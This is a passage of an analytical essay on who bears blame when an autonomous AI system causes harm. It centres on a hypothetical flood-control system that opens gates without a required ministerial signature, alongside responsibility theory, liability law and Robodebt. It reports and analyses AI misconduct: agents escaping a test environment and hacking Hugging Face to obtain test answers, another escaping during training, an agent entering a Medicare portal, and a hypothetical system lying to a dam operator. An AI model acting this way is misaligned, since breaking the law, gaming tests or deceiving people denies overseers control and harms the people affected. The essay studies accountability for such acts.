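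The active responsibility gap causes harm before the flood, because officials who believe that a machine's unpredictability will excuse them have less reason to find out what the machine would do if the minister did not answer. Sætra calls this a moral hazard, since makers and users who do not bear the consequences of a risk tend to take more of it. If unpredictability were a defence, makers would also have a reason to build less predictable machines, or to claim that they had.

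### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Blame rarely requires exact knowledge of what will happen, so someone at the ministry could still be to blame even though nobody there could have known that the gates would open that night. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure and did not know that one was coming, but she knew that she might have one and chose to drive. The 2025 chapter concludes that losing control of events does not remove responsibility for starting them. People who deploy autonomous weapons or use self-driving cars likewise know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident can happen. The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could foresee even the kind of harm.

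Other writers make similar points about command. Sætra reports a 2018 argument by Köhler, Roughley and Sauer that a commander can be responsible for an autonomous weapon because he controls whether to use it, even if he does not control everything it does. Johannes Himmelreich also rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether such weapons do harm. In Sætra's own, cruder example, a man builds a machine that picks 0 or 1 at random every minute and fires a gun into the street whenever it picks 1. When it kills a passer-by, he tells the police that he had no idea when it would shoot, but nobody would accept that defence.

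Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that knowing about a risk is not enough. Someone who goes on holiday knows that a criminal might mug her, but she is not responsible if one does. They are right, although an example where the risk falls on other people would be better. A sober, careful driver knows that any journey could end in a child's death. If a child runs out and he cannot stop in time, few people would blame him. He foresaw the kind of harm as clearly as the man with the random gun did, but he had a good reason to drive and took proper care, whereas the man with the gun had no good reason to endanger anyone.

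Someone who foresaw a risk is therefore to blame only if taking it was unreasonable. If the ministry knew that the system handled conflicting gauge readings badly and connected it anyway, it resembles the driver who ignored her epilepsy. But if it had fixed the faults it could find and had good evidence that the system would save more lives than human staff, it resembles the careful driver. A harmful flood might then be an accident for which nobody deserves blame.

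Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp defend a version of this view, on which people can treat individual failures as accidents if the machine's overall risk is low enough. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than his colleagues is still responsible for a wrong he commits. But the employee may be at fault because he was careless that day. If the flood system is not a fitting target for blame, we can judge only the ministry's decision to install it and keep using it, and a good safety record is directly relevant to that decision.

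### What an emergency changes

Emergencies make the gap argument stronger in some respects. The river may rise in a way that the system's training data doesn't cover. Human supervision is also most likely to fail when people need it most, because roads may be closed and half the staff unable to get to work. Sparrow expected air combat to become too fast for human decisions, and he warned that an enemy could attack the communications between a machine and its overseer. A flood can also cut those communications by bringing down a telephone line.

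However, one part of this emergency was easy to foresee. Anyone who puts a system in charge of the gates and knows that the statute requires a signature can see that the water may rise while the minister is out of reach. An official buying the system could ask the developer what it would do then, and whatever the answer, somebody will have made a decision that Parliament can examine. If the gates would stay shut, a ministry that buys the system accepts that a town may flood. If they would open, the ministry is buying the built-in bypass. If the developer does not know, the ministry can demand tests or refuse to connect the system.

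Defenders of the gap can reply that almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough. Everyone knows that a machine "might do something harmful", but an engineer can't use that knowledge. A description can support blame only if it is specific enough for officials to have acted on it. "The system might open the gates without a signature" meets that standard, because the ministry could have tested for it or fitted a lock that only the minister could release. Leaving the lock off would be a choice, though not automatically a wrong one, since fitting it might have drowned the town.

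A gap is more plausible when the system does something that nobody had considered. Suppose the only equipment it controls is the gates, but it can also send messages. To get a hydroelectric company upstream to hold water back, it falsely tells the company that a dam is cracking. The company shuts the dam's outlets and the town stays dry, but the shutdown causes a blackout in which a hospital patient dies. Even a careful ministry might not have thought of that lie. But a developer in 2026 knows that AI agents have entered other people's computer systems without authorisation, and should have asked whether this one needed to send messages to outsiders. Each such incident that becomes public makes it harder to claim that nobody could have imagined the next one.

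### Taking responsibility without being at fault

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that there may be nobody to blame and argues that people should take responsibility anyway. In one example, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. People expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even though they did not do it. If they only scolded the child, as someone at the next table might, they would seem to have misunderstood what it is to be a parent. Goetze also cites Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Others tell him he is not to blame, but they would not expect him to feel as a spectator does.

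Goetze calls the relation in these cases moral entanglement. It arises when nobody can say exactly where one person's agency ends and another's begins. Developers are entangled with a learning system because they choose its training data and rewards and decide when training is finished. Goetze extends this to the people who authorise and use a system, including policy-makers, and holds that they should apologise for the harm, explain it and compensate the victims where they can. The minister could do all of this at the farms without admitting a fault she did not commit.

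Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever autonomous machines do. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this a form of scapegoating. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener also rejects the idea that a commander could accept blame and punishment in advance. He argues instead that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by a machine by declaring that they are, even after the event, much as they can permit something by consenting to it.

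Kiener's version is easier to defend. A minister who announces that she will take the blame can make herself the person the farmers are entitled to question, though she does not come to deserve the blame, just as an innocent person does not become guilty by confessing. This may matter more for a private company, where it can be unclear who should face the victims, than for a ministry, whose head already has to answer to parliament. Kiener's version also leaves the culpability gap open, as Goetze's account does. In Gross's model the public may condemn the official who comes forward, and condemning the minister would be unjust if she came forward only out of decency.

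### Hobbes on authors and actors

Sætra thinks the gap is an illusion, made convincing by the complexity of modern machines. Hobbes distinguished an author, who owns an action, from an actor, who performs it with the author's authority. Sætra argues that a machine can at most be an actor, so its actions belong to some human author. On this view, when the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, the real winners were its programmers, even if they played Go badly. Likewise, if a weak man built a powerful exoskeleton and used it to win a contest of strength, he would be the winner, provided the rules allowed exoskeletons. By the same reasoning, the ministry flooded the farms, because it put the system in charge of the gates.

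Hobbes's own theory gives the ministry a possible defence. In *Leviathan*, a covenant does not bind the author if the actor exceeded his authority in making it. The ministry could say that it authorised the system to run the gates lawfully, and that a flood without a signature was outside that authority. A human director who exceeded his powers would own the act himself. But if a machine cannot own an act, no one would seem to own this flood, and the gap in responsibility would return.

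Sætra would probably answer that a machine's errors are design failures, for which the humans behind it are responsible whatever instructions they gave. That rule seems sensible, but it no longer depends on authorisation. It is closer to strict liability, which Sætra also supports and under which someone must pay for harm even if no fault is proved. He regards the allocation of responsibility as a political question and expressly leaves aside whether the people concerned acted wrongly. His account would therefore help a court decide who must pay the farmers, but Parliament would need further evidence before condemning anyone.

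### Whether a gap would be bad

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke report that Daniel Tigard denies that any moral responsibility gap exists, arguing that the ways people hold each other responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Peter Königs argues that it is unclear when such gaps occur and why they would matter.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* addresses the second of Königs's doubts by considering two purposes of blame. One is prevention, but a programmer may be able to stop a machine from repeating a mistake even if no one is blameworthy. The other is to affirm the victim's worth. The chapter agrees that it is desirable to name somebody who deserves punishment, but notes that a funeral also affirms a dead person's worth. It concludes that neither purpose makes a responsibility gap a moral tragedy.

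This argument is less persuasive when the machine belongs to a government. A programmer can correct the flood system only if the ministry pays for the work and wants the behaviour to change, and the ministry may be content with a system that saves towns by breaking the law. A state funeral would honour the two people who died, but their families might still find it insulting if nobody had explained why the gates opened.

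A gap would also weaken the deterrent in Gross's model. If everyone agreed in advance that nobody deserves blame for what a machine does, a government that wanted something illegal done would have a good reason to let a machine do it. Königs is right that a single gap after an accident may not matter much. Gaps matter more if officials can create them on purpose, although those officials would be blameworthy for doing so.

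### Whether to leave tragic choices to machines

According to a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced on the Blog of the APA, computers should never make management decisions because nobody can hold a computer accountable. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke start from a similar principle and argue that a person's freedom to act in society depends on recognising the same freedom in others and being open to blame or punishment for violating it. They conclude that machines have no right to act freely because they cannot meet this condition.

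They think it would be hasty to stop using machines, given the benefits. In their view, the user, whether a person, a company or a state, lends the machine some freedom and is responsible for what the machine does with it. They compare this limited responsibility to that of somebody who helps an old man load furniture into a car without knowing that the man is stealing it. It seems more natural to say that the helper owes the furniture's owner an explanation, and perhaps some help in getting it back, but does not deserve blame.

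Their principle restricts governments more than they conclude. A private person who sends a robot on an errand lends it a freedom she has. The ministry was never free to flood land without the minister's signature, so it had no such freedom to lend. The system therefore had no right to open the gates, even to save the town, and the ministry must answer for putting it in a position to do so.

Danaher drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). In a tragic choice, every option does some wrong, and bearing responsibility for one is a heavy burden. People may deceive themselves that the choice was not tragic, make it and live with the consequences, or pass the choice and its burden to someone else. Passing it to a machine could reduce the total burden if people accept a responsibility gap. Danaher claims only that such gaps are sometimes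 welcome.

The flood shows why this could be attractive. A night operator who had opened the gates himself might think about the two deaths for the rest of his life, even if everyone told him he had done the right thing, and sparing him that is worth something. But in Gross's model the tragic question is also one for the public, and everyone may find it easier to avoid if a machine makes the decision. The built-in bypass spared the minister a painful choice by taking away the farmers' only assurance that an elected person would have to make it.

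Parliament could keep some of the benefit by passing a law beforehand that allows the system to flood farmland to save a town and promises to compensate the farmers. Its members would have to debate that rule in public, but nobody would have to decide during an emergency whether to flood a particular farm. Since the flood would then be lawful, Danaher's argument supports passing such a law more than it supports letting a machine break the existing one.

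## Dividing the blame among developer, ministry, minister and operator

An inquiry into the flood might find that many people were each a little at fault. Suppose one ministry official wrote the system's specification and forgot to say what should happen if the minister did not answer. Another cut the testing from eight weeks to five to meet a deadline. A manager reduced the night shift from two operators to one. At the developer, an engineer saw the system act without authorisation in a trial and mentioned it in an appendix that nobody read. Each of them can say that their own mistake would have done no harm if the others had done their jobs.

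The political theorist Thompson (1980) argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that it is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for what a modern state does, because so many officials contribute to it in so many ways. He called this the problem of many hands.

### Blaming the top, blaming everyone

One common response is to blame whoever is in charge. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that political leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that people often then stop looking for anyone else at fault. If the minister was under anaesthetic and the fault lay in the testing, blaming her would fault the wrong person and spare the official who cut the tests.

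The alternative is to blame the ministry as a whole, since it can pay compensation and change its procedures. But if only the organisation is responsible, everyone in it is equally to blame or equally excused, including the hydrologist who had warned against launching early. Individuals will also bear many of the consequences, since only they can respond on the organisation's behalf. Thompson has no objection to organisations being fined or sued, as long as the search for responsible individuals continues.

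Under Thompson's own test, officials are personally responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped to cause it, provided they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He matches these conditions with the excuses officials make. The official who cut the tests might say that somebody else would have cut them if he had refused. That may be true, but he still cut them. He might also say that his superior ordered it. An order reduces his freedom but rarely removes it, because he could have objected in writing.

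The test works better if the inquiry describes the outcome narrowly. One person caused the failure to test for an unanswered call, even if nobody caused "the flood". Thompson makes the same point about the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, where it is easier to find who skipped the usual safety precautions than who caused the whole environmental disaster. He also argues that senior officials can be responsible without having foreseen what a particular subordinate would do, because some failures are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them.

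Even when a thorough inquiry has blamed everyone for exactly what they did, their faults can add up to much less than the harm of two deaths and 200 ruined farms. Thompson therefore wants inquiries to separate individual errors from defects in the organisation's design, and then to name people who must watch for those defects, so that the public knows whom to blame if one returns.

Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, for leaving out individual errors. The commission said it did not aim to assign individual blame, and its report used phrases such as "information was not shared", which hid who had failed to share it and left readers unable to tell which jobs needed to change. An inquiry into the flood that reported only "a failure of coordination" would likewise not help whoever had to rewrite the night procedures. The overseer, like Abbott and Sarch's "Responsible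 Person", should not be somebody junior whom the ministry appoints to take the blame. Thompson requires that overseers have the independence and information to do the job.

### Too many culprits and none

In the problem of many hands, several people meet the conditions for blame, unlike in a responsibility gap, where nobody does. The two can look alike from outside because in both cases Parliament asks who is to blame and gets no clear answer. A better investigation can solve much of the problem of many hands by finding out who did what.

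Blame does not have to be divided the way compensation is, though people may treat it as if it did. If the flood did £40 million of damage, a court might order the developer to pay £10 million and the ministry £30 million, and the more one pays, the less the other owes. But if two officials each knew that the system would flood land unlawfully, and each signed the form that connected it to the gates, both can be fully to blame. A third official's signature would not reduce the guilt of the other two.

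The philosopher Philip Pettit has described a further possibility, a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that theorists reach such conclusions too quickly. That seems a sensible warning to an inquiry, which should not declare the ministry guilty and all its staff innocent until it has looked at what each person contributed.

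### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Computers make it harder to do this. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that hands important jobs to computers, and Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) have revisited them for systems that learn from data:

- Many hands: programmers, managers, suppliers and users all contribute to what a computer system does.
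- Bugs: developers treat errors as an unavoidable feature of software, so no error seems to be anybody's fault.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine as if it were a moral agent.
- Ownership without liability: companies claim the rights that come with owning software and disclaim responsibility for the harm it does.

One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Some of them died. A programmer's mistakes in the software killed them only because the manufacturer had removed the mechanical safety locks that earlier models had, and operators had grown used to the machine stopping with error messages they didn't understand.

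Machine learning makes the excuse about bugs more plausible. A developer can say that every statistical model has an error rate, so the system was bound to open the gates wrongly sometimes. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the rate was acceptable or whether anybody told the ministry what it was. A lock on the gates would also have stopped most of the errors from doing harm. The ministry should check the contract for ownership without liability. If the developer's terms exclude all responsibility for how the system behaves, the officials who signed them accepted a risk on behalf of the farmers.

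### What developers tell their models about breaking the law

A developer that has published rules about lawbreaking can hardly say it never thought about the subject. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them not to take illegal actions and makes no general exception for emergencies. It also tells them not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality.

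Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement but leads to a similar result in a case like the flood. Anthropic asks Claude to express disagreement through legitimate channels and not to take high-stakes actions that the people responsible for it have forbidden or would forbid if asked. The company admits that an AI that never acts against human oversight will hold back even when acting would be right. It accepts this because nobody can yet check an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to trust it with exceptions. The constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a ministry that buys a custom system should ask which rules apply.

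A flood system that followed either document would probably have kept ringing the minister, warned the operator and left the gates shut. That design is defensible because it leaves the decision with the minister, but the developer should tell the ministry about it so the ministry can make sure somebody is always available to sign.

If the system opened the gates despite the rule, the rule shows that the developer had foreseen this kind of conduct, but not that the developer was careless. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* (July 2026), the law professor Weil notes that OpenAI's models broke its model specification when they hacked Hugging Face that month. OpenAI had written a rule against such conduct, trained the models to follow it and tested them in an isolated environment, and Weil does not think these precautions were obviously careless.

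### The three variants of the flood

In the accurate-forecast variant, opening the gates may have been the right thing to do, so the humans' main fault would be leaving the choice to a machine. The ministry's officials could have foreseen an unanswered call, so they meet all of Thompson's conditions unless somebody above them refused to let them test for it. The minister is harder to judge, because being under anaesthetic excuses her for missing the call but, if the operation had been in her diary for weeks, not for failing to plan for it, such as by having the prime minister appoint an acting minister for the day. The operator could have shut the gates, but he had only minutes, and shutting them would have drowned the town if the system was right.

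In the faulty-sensor case, most of the blame is probably for poor maintenance. Thompson observes that people who know about a defect often lack the power to fix it, while those who have the power may not know about it. A technician who reported the broken gauge three times and had no budget to replace it is not to blame, but the manager who received the reports and did nothing probably is. The developer is to blame if it knew that the system gave one gauge more weight than several others and did not disclose this. The operator should have shut the gates if a second gauge on his screen showed a normal river level and he had time to compare the two.

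The built-in bypass is the easiest case, because the officials faced no emergency when they decided to break the statute. The minister is as much to blame as they are if she asked for the arrangement or deliberately avoided learning about it, but not if her predecessor set it up and nobody told her.

| Party | Accurate forecast | Faulty sensor | Built-in bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | To blame if it hid or buried test results about unauthorised acts | To blame if it knew that the system handled conflicting readings badly and kept quiet | To blame if it built the bypass knowing what it was for |
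| Ministry officials | To blame for never settling what the system should do without a signature | To blame for ignoring reports about the gauge, or for relying on one gauge | To blame for planning to break the statute |
| Minister | To blame only for a foreseeable absence with no plan for it | To blame only if warnings reached her and she ignored them | To blame if she ordered it, knew of it or avoided knowing |
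| Operator | Answerable, but probably not to blame | To blame only if he had a conflicting reading and time to act | To blame, to a lesser degree, if he knew and told nobody |

Although the operator was the only person awake who could have stopped the flood, he bears little of the blame, because other people had decided how much he would know when he had to act.

### Whether the machine's act counts as the ministry's

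A court deciding who pays might first ask whether opening the gates was legally the ministry's decision at all. An Australian taxpayer called Pintarich lost a case over a similar question in 2018. The tax office had sent him a letter, generated by a computer from details an officer had typed in, saying that he could settle his debt by paying a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, but the office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

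The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The officer had never decided to waive the interest, so there was no decision for the office to honour. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that automated systems were making the expectation that a human mind must first reach a conclusion outdated.

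On the majority's reasoning, the ministry could argue that it never decided to flood the farms, because no official had reached that conclusion. This would not defeat a claim for damages, which depends on harm, not on whether there was a "decision". But it could make it harder to ask a court to declare the decision unlawful, which may be what the bereaved families want most. Parliament can rule out this argument with a sentence of legislation. Australia's social security law already treats a decision made by an authorised computer program as a decision of the head of the department.

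### Negligence, employers and wild animals

To win in negligence, the farmers would have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused their losses. Courts can readily judge this for a broken gauge, because there are maintenance schedules and engineers can say how often a gauge should be checked. It is much harder to show that a developer trained a model carelessly. Weil explains that a plaintiff would have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training and containing an advanced model, when developers themselves cannot verify whether a model is safe and the developer holds most of the evidence. The farmers may therefore be able to hold the ministry liable for poor maintenance but not the developer for careless training, even if the training was the worse failure.

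Employers face a stricter rule. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and instructed them. If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable. Weil explains that this rule does not extend to AI agents under present American law, because an agent is neither an employee nor a legal person with duties to others, so it commits no wrong for which the rule could make a company liable. The main federal hacking statute applies to people who access a computer "intentionally", and Congress wrote it with humans in mind.

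Legislators could open this route by giving AI systems duties, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. Companies would then be liable for what a system did while pursuing its assigned task. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable if a bouncer handles a customer too roughly but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a top score on their assigned test, so OpenAI would probably be liable. The flood system was also pursuing its assigned task, preventing floods in towns, so the ministry would be liable too.

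However, the bouncer rule has the odd result that the worse a developer does at giving its system the right goals, the safer the developer is from this kind of claim. If training had given the system a strange goal that nobody intended, the system's acts would probably fall outside its job, and the developer would not be liable under the rule.

Weil's preferred replacement avoids this by dropping the question of fault. People who blast with explosives or keep wild animals are strictly liable when the danger that makes the activity hazardous causes harm, because much of the risk remains however careful they are. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI should be treated the same way. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, starting while they still use a model only internally, since the Hugging Face intrusion came from a test, not a product on sale. Because some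 disasters would be too large for any insurer or developer to pay for, Weil suggests that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents, in proportion to the uninsurable risk the developer took. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make a developer liable, however careful it was, when its system does something that would be a wrong if a human did it, provided that no user or intermediary intended it or was negligent.

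This suits the developer, which chooses how much risk to take and profits from it, but it suits a flood agency less well. A ministry that had to pay for every farm it flooded, but nothing for a town it failed to save, would have a financial reason to leave the gates shut. Parliament could correct that by making the ministry pay for both kinds of loss, though this would be expensive.

Suing a government is also harder than suing a company. In the United States, the Flood Control Act of 1928 protects the federal government from liability for damage by flood waters, and in 1972 the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* that people cannot sue to hold it strictly liable for dangerous activities. The farmers would do better to claim that the government took their property, since the court accepted in 2012 that even a temporary flood can require compensation on that ground.

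### Whom the Robodebt inquiry blamed

An Australian inquiry sought to identify the individuals responsible for an unlawful automated system. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used the system, known as Robodebt, to reclaim money from people who had received welfare payments. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as evidence of what the person had earned in each. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If she had received benefits in the second half and truthfully reported no income, the government would say she had been overpaid. The government claimed about A$1.7 billion in this way from more than 400,000 people, and conceded in court in 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

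The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and blamed ministers and officials, not the computer. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why his department's advice that the scheme needed new legislation had disappeared. Morrison rejected the findings against him. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department that ran the scheme, had done nothing of substance when she learned that it might be illegal, and that another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism. A sealed chapter referred further individuals, not publicly named, for possible civil or criminal proceedings.

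These findings follow Thompson's test closely. Holmes asked what each person did, what they knew or should have found out, and whether they could have stopped the scheme. Many people had built it, but she could still distinguish their roles, partly because officials had left emails and legal advice. Robodebt is the real case most like the built-in bypass, although no emergency excused it.

Sanctions came slowly and were mild compared with the findings. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times between them, but it could not penalise those who had left, including Campbell. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the people referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025.

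### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In the two best-known incidents of 2026, nobody had told the AI system to break the law. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in July when its agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. Hugging Face investigated first and recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It could not tell whose agents they were until OpenAI came forward, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. In its own account, published in August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

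California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, reports his claim that the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable". Weil's doubts about proving negligence show how heavily a negligence case would depend on that claim. But Bonta relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and he argues in part that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which he can try to prove from the company's statements.

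The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before a human stopped it. If a court accepts that account, the September escape would be stronger evidence of fault than the July intrusion, because by then OpenAI had been warned. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is close to the excuse about bugs that Nissenbaum describes. A company can still be at fault for failing to guard against a problem that its whole industry shares.

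The state wants each defendant to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI, though a court might count violations differently. The orders the state seeks could cost OpenAI far more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

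California's lawsuit names two OpenAI organisations as defendants, along with 100 unidentified parties whom the state may name later, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. So far, the case blames the company collectively, and Thompson warned against stopping there. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit over the safety of ChatGPT also named the chief executive personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

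On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI says it learned of this only in August, and it told the government in September. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* quotes him as saying "we are sorry" and reports that he accepted that OpenAI should have alerted the government sooner. In Goetze's terms, Kwon was taking responsibility for a machine's act, but the delay was a human failing, for which the company could apologise in the ordinary way.

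The parliamentary committee and the government each looked into the incident. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports the committee's early advice that independent experts should work inside the leading AI companies. The government's rapid review was less independent than Thompson would want. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered, was one of the agencies that ran the review, and that the government published the recommendations without the findings. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether anyone at the agency had left the portal poorly protected.

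No prosecution had followed by the time the government responded in November. Australia's federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to a news aggregator's summary, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

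His government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and promised a regulator with power to impose penalties. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The committee's final report followed with 46 recommendations, but *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, points out that none of them changes the law by itself. One would stop regulators from penalising companies on the basis of their mandatory disclosures about possible unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. This should encourage companies to report early. It is also more lenient than Gross's requirement that an official admit the wrong with no protection from the consequences.

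One idea the government will consider is a new offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would commit the offence if an AI model it developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not need to show that the machine or any one employee intended anything. In the case of the flood, the offence could apply to a developer that ignored its own test results. As the review describes it, though, the offence covers the company that develops the model, so it would not cover the ministry that connected the system to the gates unless Parliament added public authorities.

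## Whether condemning the machine shields the people who deployed it

The Robodebt commission, California's lawsuit and the Medicare inquiries all pursued people or companies, so they cannot show how blaming a machine affects the blame people receive. A dispute at Stanford's medical centre comes closer. Joo recounts in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that only 7 of the hospital's more than 1,300 resident doctors received early Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, although some administrators and remote workers were on the list. The hospital's leaders apologised but attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms". Some protesting residents chanted "Algorithm sucks" while holding signs that read "We don't trust them", so they apparently distrusted the leaders as well as the algorithm.

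If Parliament condemned the flood system, the public might react in any of three ways:

- Replacement: people blame the machine instead of the ministry. If they would otherwise have rated the ministry's blame at 80 out of 100, they might now rate it at 50.
- Addition: people blame the machine as well as the ministry. The ministry's rating stays at 80, or rises because it left such a decision to a machine.
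- Misdirection: the ministry's rating falls, but the blame lands on people who deserve it less, such as the operator or even the farmers.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She called this misdirection of blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot abruptly disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. They made serious errors, but the automation had helped make such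 errors likely.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators criticised the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that the software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez, the only one who faced a criminal charge, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports that Arizonans directed their anger at the machines, attacking self-driving cars and harassing passengers who had no connection with the accident.

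The flood operator is in a similar position to Vasquez, though he did nothing as careless. Anyone who reads the log will see that he left the gates open, but may find it harder to see how little time and information he had. Condemning the machine might help him, because people who think the system did wrong may be less inclined to blame someone in the control room.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found evidence that people hold a human team member more responsible for a harmful mistake when the other member is an AI system than when it is another human. In four experiments with about 1,800 people, participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story didn't indicate which member had caused it. The difference in responsibility ranged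 from 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. It appeared even when participants had to imagine that they were the human, although people usually prefer to blame somebody else.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the result to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI system had less freedom to choose, so they assumed the human had exercised any discretion there was. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not preregister the studies (publicly commit to an analysis plan beforehand), and every scenario involved bank loans. The effect may also depend on participants not being told who caused the mistake, whereas in the flood case everyone knows the machine opened the gates.

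### Citizens' blame for public authorities

The best evidence that blame for a machine can replace blame for officials comes from China. Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, asked 1,098 Chinese citizens to judge administrative errors. Participants blamed the authorities less when an AI system had made the decision, or helped an official make it, than when a human had decided alone. Information about how deserving the victims were increased the blame. Using a machine might therefore give a ministry some protection from blame, but the ministry could lose that protection once newspapers interviewed the families of the two people who died.

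American respondents gave judges no such protection. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy described a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others, the judge agrees or disagrees with a recommendation of probation or prison from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. They presented these versions to two representative samples, of 923 and 1,842 people.

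Ozer and colleagues had predicted that following the algorithm would reduce the judge's blame, but respondents blamed the judge about 9 per cent more for following its advice, and about 6 per cent more for rejecting it, than for deciding alone. They blamed the algorithm for recommending probation in addition to blaming the judge, as the addition hypothesis predicts. The increases were small, and a further experiment with 1,423 people found no significant difference either way. Its results suggest that some respondents, including one who commented that judges "hold the office", thought a judge who followed the algorithm had given up a duty to use his own judgement.

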